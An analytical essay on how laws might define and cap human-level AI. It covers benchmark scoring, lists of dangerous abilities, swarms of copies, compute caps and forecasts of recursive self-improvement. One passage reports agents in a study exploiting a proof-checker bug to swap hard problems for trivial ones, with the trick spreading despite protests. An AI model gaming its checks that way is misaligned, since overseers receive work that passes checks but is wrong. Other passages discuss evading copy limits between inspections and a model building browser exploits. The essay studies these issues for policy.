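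"None on any task" makes the models look weaker than they are, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch, a specialist research group, also holds the models to the standard it applies to its own staff, and a median adult would very likely fail the same tasks. The test therefore shows that these models are below a competent Epoch employee, but not how they compare with most people.

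Other tests of paid work give conflicting results. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from across the American economy, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts by early 2026. Epoch AI noted that the economic effects remained muted and concluded that the benchmark did not fully reflect the work. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on only 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's release.

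### Questions that most people get right

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for failures on much simpler material. For *Humanity's First Exam*, they wrote 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the mugs in the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They kept an original only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right.

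The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which is sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences in accuracy become much larger on this measure because one error fails the whole set. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the sixteen-answer measure.

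This is less clearly below human level than the exam's name suggests. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, so the best models beat them on a single try, even though the questions were chosen partly because models fail at them. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or have them repeat a question, so there is no human figure for consistency. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each of the four questions in a family, they would get all four right about 68% of the time. The true figure is likely higher, because people who understand one variant will probably manage the rest, but it may not be above 92%.

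The clearest difference is that the models and people struggle with different questions. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones, and the models were the opposite. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. A model's abilities are therefore not just a person's abilities scaled up or down, and the comparison would vary by category whichever person was chosen, from the median adult to the best expert.

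### One set of scores, several verdicts

An examiner who wants a single verdict has to combine uneven scores, and the choice of method can change the verdict. Suppose two systems take tests of five skills, where a score of 100 on each test matches a competent professional in that field.

| Skill | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 170 | 95 |
| Writing software | 120 | 95 |
| Drafting contracts | 100 | 95 |
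| Planning research | 60 | 95 |
| Reading diagrams | 50 | 95 |

The common ways of combining the scores give these results:

| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 (at human level) | 95 (just below) |
| Average, counting anything over 100 as 100 | 82 (below) | 95 (just below) |
| Weakest skill | 50 (far below) | 95 (just below) |
| Strongest skill | 170 (far above) | 95 (just below) |
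| Skills that match or exceed 100 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Skills that exceed 100 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

System A is at human level if judged by its average score, below it if judged by its weakest skill, and above it if judged by its strongest. In a simple average, its 90 extra points in theorems and software cancel out the 90 points it lacks in planning and diagrams, though an employer could not use the extra skills in place of the missing ones. If points above human level are not counted, System A scores lower than System B, which is not better than a professional at anything.

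The result depends as much on the list of skills as on the rule. System A averages 82.5 if theorems are left off the list and 112.5 if diagrams are left off. The scale is also somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide how many points a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is worth.

The same happens with real scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra was released, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the index's software engineering benchmarks. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the older GPT-5 scores 57% on a test of ten cognitive domains, but roughly 24% once the scoring penalises an uneven profile.

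Each of these rules suits a different purpose. An employer who wants to replace a worker has to look at the weakest skill the job requires, which is roughly how Epoch's standard works. Somebody worried about cyberattacks should look at the strongest relevant skill. An average gives a rough idea of overall progress, but it doesn't show whether a system can replace a worker or help with a cyberattack.

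### "Match or exceed" in court

According to its sponsors' summary, the American bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If a court took "a broad range" to mean most of the skills tested, System A would be illegal, because it reaches 100 on three of the five. Later descriptions of the bill use only "exceed". Under that wording System A would be legal, because it exceeds professionals at two skills and only equals them at contract drafting. Whoever writes the list of skills can also change the count by dividing mathematics into ten branches or merging it with software.

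A trial over GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would go much the same way. The prosecution could cite the mathematical proofs, the parity with experts on GDPval and the single-try results on Humanity's First Exam. It could also cite an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this effectively human parity on that benchmark. The defence could answer with Epoch's tasks and the 84% of freelance projects that Fable 5 failed. It could also cite Mantell and Stewart, who report that top players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting of the strategy game Slay the Spire, while the best model wins 20%. Even if all of this evidence were accurate, the judge would have no rule for weighing it.

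Legislators could supply the rule by naming a test, a group of people to compare systems against, and a pass mark. For instance, they could forbid any system that equals paid professionals on half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A developer could then find out whether its system was legal. But that law would permit a system that had proved the Riemann hypothesis if it was still too weak at work such as animation to reach the pass mark.

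A strict reading of "general" might require human-level performance in every skill. If all of System A's scores rose by 50 points, its diagram reading, its weakest skill, would reach 100, and the system would only just count as human-level under this standard. Its theorem-proving would by then be at 220. If AI keeps an uneven profile as it improves, a law that permits systems up to this standard will also permit abilities far beyond any person's. The step from there to superintelligence could be short, because the system might only need to improve at the skills where it was still ordinary.

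Developers might instead fix the weak skills first, which would make the models' abilities more even. There is some sign of this in Humanity's First Exam, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the sixteen-in-a-row measure and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. More even abilities would make the term "human level" easier to apply, but a law built around the models' present weaknesses could then go out of date within a few releases.

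### Drawing the line at dangerous abilities

A legislature could avoid the problem by listing dangerous abilities instead of making general comparisons, as the British bill does with its precursor skills. An examiner would then not have to average a system's skill at hacking with its skill at animation. Examiners can determine fairly definitely whether a system can break into a well-defended browser, and Epoch has shown how. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

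This seems the better basis for a rule about near-term harm, but the examiner has to count successes differently from an employer. An attacker can try sixteen times and needs to succeed only once, so a model too unreliable to employ could still be capable enough to ban. Humanity's First Exam suggests how much this matters, at least on easy questions. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had an 18.6% chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right, against 92.4% for the strongest, but its chance of getting at least one right was 98.8%, against 100%.

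A law that prohibits AI based on a list of dangerous abilities cannot guarantee that human-level AI will be legal. In Epoch's October test of office work, models that anyone can download struggled even with well-defined tasks. Yet GLM-5.3 is one of these models, and it can attack a browser with more than 200 million users. If its hacking ability exceeds the legal limit, the law bans a system well short of human level. A legislature could raise the limit to keep such systems legal, but it would then allow AI that can carry out such attacks.

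The list also sets no limit on general ability, and some of the fields it leaves out contribute to AI itself. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that has found better circuits for chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computation in training a modern model. Few people would put matrix multiplication on a list of dangerous abilities, though progress in it makes every later AI system cheaper to build.

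## Copies and speed: Google DeepMind's routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Cheaper computation also lets an operator run more copies of the model it already has. A capability ceiling does not prevent this, because each copy is exactly as capable as the one examiners approved. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, one of which is running human-level systems in large groups. If that route works, a law could hold every individual system at human level and still fail to prevent superintelligence.

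### What AI gains from more computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of AI over people that grow as computers get faster or more plentiful. An AI system can take in and produce information very quickly, and current models can read several books in seconds. It can think faster if each step of its computation runs faster, and it can follow many lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. Today's models are also probably far from the limit of what a machine could memorise.

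The other advantages exist because an AI system is a file. Its operator can move it to a better computer, perhaps while it is running, or copy it together with everything it has learned on the job. One system with a year's experience of a company's accounts can become a thousand such systems in the time it takes to load them. Copies can also pool what they learn by exchanging full records of their work, and identical copies can share the numerical adjustments that training makes to a model. But Genewein and colleagues caution that a system that only studies records of another's decisions may not learn to make good ones itself.

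Human organisations grow much more slowly. It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a researcher, who then starts work without the memories of older colleagues. People also benefit from faster computers, but only as users.

### Four routes and what a ceiling would catch

The four routes do not exclude one another, and progress on one can speed up the rest. A law that capped the ability of each individual model would affect them differently:

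| Route | What would happen | Main uncertainty | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers train larger models with more data and compute | Whether ability keeps rising with scale | Blocks it, if tests detect the stronger model |
| New paradigms | Researchers replace today's methods of building AI | Nobody can predict what they will find | Blocks it, if the tests suit the new kind of system |
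| Groups of agents | Many human-level systems work together | How a group's ability grows with its size | None, because no single model improves |
| Recursive improvement | AI does the research that produces better AI | Whether progress accelerates or fizzles out | Blocks the resulting model, but not the research |

Scaling is the route with the longest record. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Developers may run out of high-quality text before 2030, but they can use computing power to make more data, for instance by having a model reason at length and training its successor on the best results. Genewein and colleagues do not expect brute force to be enough. Chess programs, for example, became strong by getting better at choosing which moves to examine, since no computer can examine them all.

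A new paradigm might use chips modelled on neurons, or train systems by trial and error from the start instead of on human text. If it needed much less computing power than current methods, it could stay under a cap on training compute.

Groups of agents pose the most serious problem for a rule that permits AI only up to human level. Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations that solve problems beyond any of their members, as a research institute does. A single organiser might direct the group. Human executives can talk to only a few people, so large organisations need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every worker. Even without an organiser, AI systems that trade services with one another could produce results that no participant planned or understands, as financial markets do.

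The benefit of identical copies working together is less clear. Human groups do well partly because they can work on many things at once and partly because their members know different things. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, and they might come to know somewhat different things through different instructions and experience. But Genewein and colleagues observe that such groups today often gain from parallel work and not from specialisation.

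Genewein and colleagues still think that numbers and speed might be enough to produce superintelligence, even if no single system exceeded human level. They find it hard to argue that running millions or billions of human-level systems, each orders of magnitude faster than now, would not be the step to superintelligence.

### How lawful copies could add up to a superintelligence

Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so we can estimate how many copies of a human-level AI would reach it. Fifty thousand experts working for ten years put in 500,000 person-years, and a superintelligence should do better in about a tenth of the time. If a law permitted systems as good as a solid expert in every field, a company could run 50,000 copies of one at ten times human speed, and each copy would be legal. Within a year, the copies would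 also put in 500,000 person-years. If they cooperated as well as people do, they would match the experts in the time the definition allows. The copies would probably do better, since the hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010.

The argument is weaker if the law permits only systems at the level of the median adult. Fifty thousand average adults could not do the work of a research field in ten years, because they would lack most of the necessary knowledge, and it is not obvious that five million could. Copying therefore undermines the limit most if "human-level" means the level of top experts.

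At first only a few companies could afford to run 50,000 expert-level copies, but the price would fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, after a decade the world could run ten billion copies for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

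Spending may not keep growing at that pace. Better hardware and algorithms alone multiply to 4.5, and Genewein and colleagues use a factor of four to be cautious. At that rate, the cost of a workload that takes $1 billion of computing today would fall as follows:

| Years from now | Cost of the same workload |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 2 | $62.5 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million |
| 6 | $244,000 |
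| 8 | $15,300 |
| 10 | $954 |

If those 500,000 person-years cost $1 billion at the start, or $2,000 each, a handful of companies and governments could buy them. With prices falling fourfold a year, a small business could buy them six years later, and almost anybody could four years after that. Nobody knows the real starting price, because nobody has a system that could do the work. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate. If costs halved every year, the workload would still cost less than $1 million after ten years. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster than fourfold, by a factor of five to thirteen each year since 2023, though some of that comes from competition between suppliers.

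This could slow down if more advanced systems each need much more computing power than current ones, or if developers use most of the new chips for training and simulation. Neither would make an existing system more expensive to run.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a much larger population of a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. They would do 100 billion person-years of work every year, about 27 times as much as the world's whole workforce and as much as 200,000 of Google DeepMind's hypothetical expert projects.

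Kokotajlo offers this as a reason for hope. He thinks that if those researchers were aligned and honest, they could plausibly work out how to align superintelligence within a few years. Under his plan, countries would agree to pause AI at the level of top human experts so that this research could happen before anyone built something stronger. But a billion such researchers together might already be a superintelligence by Google DeepMind's definition.

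### Why a billion copies do less than a billion times the work

Multiplying copies by speed in this way assumes that work divides perfectly, which it rarely does, because some steps depend on others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task for a group of agents as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. However many agents are available, the task takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

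Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967, gives the resulting limit. If a fraction *s* of a task must happen in sequence and *N* equal workers share the rest, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose 5% of the task is sequential. Ten copies would finish it 6.9 times faster than one copy, 100 copies 16.8 times faster, and 1,000 copies 19.6 times faster. No number of copies could make it 20 times faster, so a project that would take one copy ten years would take at least six months.

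Human teams face the same limit, which affects what Amdahl's law implies for the line between human-level AI and superintelligence. Fifty thousand experts would already be within 0.1% of the twentyfold maximum, so replacing them with a billion copies working at the same pace would save almost no time. More copies could match Google DeepMind's groups of experts, but they could not finish such a project in a tenth of the time. Faster copies could, because at 100 times human speed, six months of sequential thinking would take less than two days.

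The gains from speed are limited too, because some steps consist of waiting. Cells don't divide faster when a scientist thinks faster, and Genewein and colleagues count the pace of the physical world among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. If waiting made up 1% of the ten-year project, the project would take at least five weeks, however fast and numerous the copies were. Waiting takes up most of a drug trial but almost none of the work in mathematics. A group of copies could therefore become superhuman at proving theorems well before it could develop medicines much faster than people do.

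Amdahl's law applies to a single task of fixed size. A billion copies could also work on a million projects at once, with a thousand copies on each, and finish each project nearly 20 times faster than one copy would.

### What experiments with groups of agents have found

Experiments so far involve much smaller groups, but they show the same kinds of losses. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) had agents repair programs with five bugs in each module, and modelled how long the work would take. On programs with eight modules, agents in parallel finished 1.43 times as fast as a single agent if checking the repairs took no time. That ratio fell to 1.04 with one-minute checks and to 0.79, slower than the single agent, with five-minute checks. Working in parallel helped more on larger programs. With 32 modules and instant checks, it cut the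 time from 15.3 minutes to 4.1.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how quickly returns diminish as a group, or "swarm", of agents grows (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). By his estimate, using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A swarm of four used about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, so in theory it would finish in half the time at twice the cost.

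If Ord's ratio held at every size, which nobody has tested, a million copies working on one problem would be worth 729 to about 15,600 times as much as one, and a billion would be worth 20,000 to 2 million times as much. Even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of a billion, but Ord had hoped for still lower returns, because they would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

Whether adding agents helps depends heavily on the type of task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 set-ups. The best kind of group did 80.8% better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. At planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of group did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent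 already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the results. The statistical model behind some of these findings accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45% threshold is rough.

Kim and colleagues also gave groups and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a group had less to work with. This is a fair way to decide how to use a fixed budget, but it understates what copying could do for someone with enough chips to give every copy a full budget.

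In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, shared their findings through a common store. Increasing the number of copies from one to sixteen raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, from 38.1% to 65.3%. The group answered questions that a single copy got wrong, so adding copies improved more than speed. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, the improvement stopped at eight copies. According to the paper, this suggests that the model itself had reached its limit.

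Such plateaus occur partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so sixteen answers can provide much less evidence than sixteen independent ones would. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula for how many members of a group contribute independent evidence. In some groups this number keeps rising as the group grows, but in others it cannot rise above a fixed limit.

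Researchers disagree about how much effort large groups of agents will lose to coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web software, notes that communication, synchronisation and duplicated work can increase as more agents join a task. But *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a research system that spends over 99% of its tokens on the workers and less than 1% on their coordinator. A comparable system spent 8% to 11% on coordination, so better design helps. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people would have to organise agents carefully, as they do companies, and would need time to learn how. He now thinks that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

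The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical about large groups, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that parallel agents add speed more than intelligence. On harder problems their gains shrink quickly and may stop, so he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. The blogger Noah Smith, who introduces the essay, mentions a possible counterexample in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents. But the underlying model's skill at mathematics may explain much of that success.

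Naam may be right about breakthroughs, but diminishing returns are a weaker barrier between human-level AI and superintelligence than they seem. Google DeepMind's definition compares a superintelligence with groups of people, and those groups also become less efficient as they grow. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and Clark reports that swarms of agents lose efficiency much as human teams do. Diminishing returns would keep a large group of expert-level copies below the threshold only if the copies cooperated noticeably worse than human experts do.

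### The wider list of frictions

Genewein and colleagues name seven frictions that could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence: a shortage of training data, the cost and supply of resources, the limits of today's neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, a possible inability to form new concepts, the problem of evaluating superhuman work, and deliberate slowdown. Several of these affect building better models much more than copying existing ones. An operator with a human-level system can copy it even if developers have run out of data and neural networks have stopped improving.

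Copies of a human-level AI might compensate for research getting harder, although they would still have to wait for experiments. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the number of artificial researchers the world could run would grow 18-fold in about 15 months, or in about two years if hardware spending stayed flat.

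Chips and electricity are the most direct constraint on copying, because every additional copy needs both. Falling costs ease this constraint each year but never remove it.

The concern about new concepts, which Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, could be more fundamental. Current models may be able to recombine human ideas without being able to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern AI model trained only on science from before Newton would have arrived at general relativity. They suggest that a large group of AIs might still far exceed human level even if this barrier held back each member. That seems doubtful for the most original research, because human research fields form new concepts. A group that could not do so would fall short of those fields, however many members it had. It could still be superhuman at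 the large amount of work that needs no new concepts.

Large groups of agents are harder to evaluate because they search so thoroughly for ways to get a good score. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof-checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. An operator who ran a million copies could receive a huge amount of work that passed every automatic check but was wrong.

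The last friction is deliberate slowdown, which includes regulation and so would include a ban on superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues think economic and military competition might override such a slowdown.

### What a limit on copies or speed would have to measure

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of AI agents, because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. OpenAI had recently put roughly 10,000 agents to work on a single problem.

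To enforce such a limit, an inspector would first have to decide what counts as one agent. A group of chips in a data centre typically holds one model and works on many users' requests at once, rather than each copy having its own machine, and software determines which parts of that work belong to the same agent. A company limited to ten agents could have each of them do a hundred jobs in turn.

A limit on all copies would also apply to ordinary services, since a popular chatbot effectively runs a copy for every conversation. The law would have to count only the copies that cooperate on one goal. This cooperation is difficult to detect from outside, because copies can work together through shared files or through separate companies that trade with one another. Genewein and colleagues think a superintelligent group could emerge from a market in AI services, in which case there might be no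 single operator to prosecute.

One clear advantage of a speed limit is that, because of Amdahl's law, even a billion copies held to human pace could not finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner than a large human team. But human pace is hard to define for a machine. Models already read and write far faster than people, so a limit on words per second would outlaw most existing products. It would also miss any model that reached the same conclusions in fewer words. Examiners could instead time a system on long sequential tasks, but the operator could run it faster after the test.

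A more practical rule would limit the total inference compute that an operator may use on one project and let the operator choose between more copies and faster ones. This fits Ord's description of swarms as "a new form of inference-scaling". Aguirre takes this approach with his caps on operation, and Kokotajlo's plan would ration the growth of computing power. Inspectors can count chips, and Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's case, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

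The cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose it allows enough computing to run 1,000 expert-level copies at human speed, and algorithms for running models become three times as efficient each year. After four years the same cap would allow 81,000 copies, more than the 50,000 in the earlier example. To hold the number at 1,000, the legislature would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.

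Regulators would also have to distinguish a single large project from ordinary service to customers. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development. This would restrain a company's own researchers, but a customer could rent a large part of the 80% and run a swarm on it. Cloud providers would therefore have to know what their largest customers were doing, or at least how much computing power each one used across all providers.

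A well-enforced cap could restore much of the distinction between human-level AI and superintelligence, because it would keep permitted systems from working together on the scale of a research field. It would work best if those systems were well below expert level, since a small group of top experts working very fast can achieve a lot. It would do less about a model already superhuman at one dangerous skill, because a single copy might be enough to cause harm.

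An operator could also break a limit on copies much faster than a limit on training. Secretly training a forbidden model takes weeks or months, and inspectors might notice in that time. To exceed a limit on copies, an operator only has to switch chips from other work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this could provide about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours. An operator could assemble a prohibited group of copies, use it for a week and disband it before the next inspection, so inspectors would need devices in the data centres that measured use continuously. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's team expects the initial verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

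## Self-improvement: forecasts of the time between human-level AI and superintelligence

Continuous monitoring of data centres is useful only if officials have time to act on what they see. One of the shortest estimates of that time comes from *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. In the default course of events behind the scenario, superintelligence arrives only two months after top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If a law permitted AI up to that level, its enforcers would have two months to notice that a developer was going further and to stop it. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

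### Why the forecast is so short

AI Futures described its forecasting model in December 2025 and has revised it since. The model simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions. In the model, AI first automates coding, to the point where a company could replace its entire coding staff. It then improves at research taste, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all AI research without people, and AI Futures calls it a superhuman AI researcher. From then on AI improves itself, and as it does so it reaches the level of top experts in other fields.

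By the time AI equals the best surgeons and tax lawyers, it has already been running AI research on its own, much faster than people could. This explains much of the short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If human researchers would need ten years to get from top-expert level to superintelligence, automated researchers making progress 60 times as fast would need two months.

The time between human-level AI and superintelligence also depends on how superintelligence is defined. AI Futures counts a system as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. That is probably a lower standard than Google DeepMind's, so a law that used Google DeepMind's definition would leave somewhat more time.

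Measuring from an earlier milestone makes a bigger difference. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three. A regulator who acted when AI could do all of a company's coding would therefore probably have much longer than two months.

AI Futures acknowledges that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. The two-month figure depends on a very rough translation of skill at AI research into general ability. In 2026 the group began to count the time developers need to retrain an AI before they benefit from a new algorithm, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely in its forecast.

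### When self-improvement speeds up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A standard equation from the economics of research shows when that is true. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Apart from a constant, software then improves at the rate

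d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *L*^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The larger it is, the more labour the next improvement takes.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research on fixed hardware, *L* rises with *A*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of AI researchers, so progress continues but slows.

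In practical terms, *r* is the number of times software doubles when research labour doubles. Small differences in it have large effects. If β is 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 23% longer | the same | 19% shorter |
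| Time for the tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| Time for all ten doublings | about 15 years | 5 years | about 28 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so the table cannot be used to predict a date, but it does show how warning time could disappear. If *r* is 1.3, the first five doublings take almost 21 months and the last five take a little over seven. An official who waited for the first five, a 32-fold improvement, would have used up three quarters of the time available. If *r* is 0.7, the same official would still have 11 years.

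The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If *r* is 1.3, ten doublings fit into two months only if the first takes about 13 days. The AI Futures forecast therefore depends on AI research already being extremely fast when the two months begin, whether or not it accelerates further.

An inspector could in principle estimate *r* early by timing successive doublings. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take 4.9 months at *r* = 1.3 and 7.4 months at *r* = 0.7. Detecting that difference would require a much more precise measure of software progress than anyone has yet.

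### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r* from history, researchers compare how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast the effort put into it grew. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that *r* could well be above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top. A regulator therefore cannot tell from historical data alone whether to prepare for gradual progress or an intelligence explosion.

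AI Futures focuses on research taste instead of efficiency. It calculates whether better taste alone, without extra chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. The calculation depends on how much more a top researcher learns from each experiment than a median one, which the forecasters estimate at about four times as much, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

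The group's answer changed a lot between its two models. In the model behind its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, which is close to the table's column for *r* = 0.7. Doublings got faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the older model. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range at other skills.

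This median is compatible with a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. The calculation leaves out new chips and better coding, which would both speed up progress, and AI research could be very fast by then even if it had stopped accelerating. But the median means that in December 2025 the group's central estimate was that research taste alone would not produce an intelligence explosion.

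### Experiments need chips

The research equation counts only labour, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory's chips can run only a thousand experiments a month, a million more AI researchers will have to share that capacity. They help only if they choose better experiments, make them smaller or learn more from each one.

How much a fixed supply of chips slows self-improvement depends on how well labour can substitute for chips. A simple assumption is that research effort equals the square root of the product of labour and computing power. With chips fixed, a hundred times as much labour would then produce only ten times as much effort, which halves *r*. An estimate of 1.4, taken from years when laboratories added both researchers and chips, would fall to 0.7 if only the number of researchers grew, and self-improvement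 would slow down instead of accelerating.

A stricter version of the objection holds that researchers and chips are complements, like drivers and lorries, so that past some point, more labour without more chips would add almost nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power came out as substitutes in one of their economic models but as complements in the other, which allowed for experiments needing more computing power as the leading AI models grew. With only four companies and a decade of data, the result depended on the choice of economic model.

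AI Futures expects that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would also adapt by shifting to research that needs more thinking and fewer chips, though its model does not include this shift. It is unclear how far this could go, because some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, which more thinking could not replace.

### What METR measured in 2026

Until late 2026 this argument relied mostly on historical trends and guesses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided better evidence after it was allowed to examine Anthropic, one of the leading developers, from the inside. A small team spent 11 weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute,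 staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

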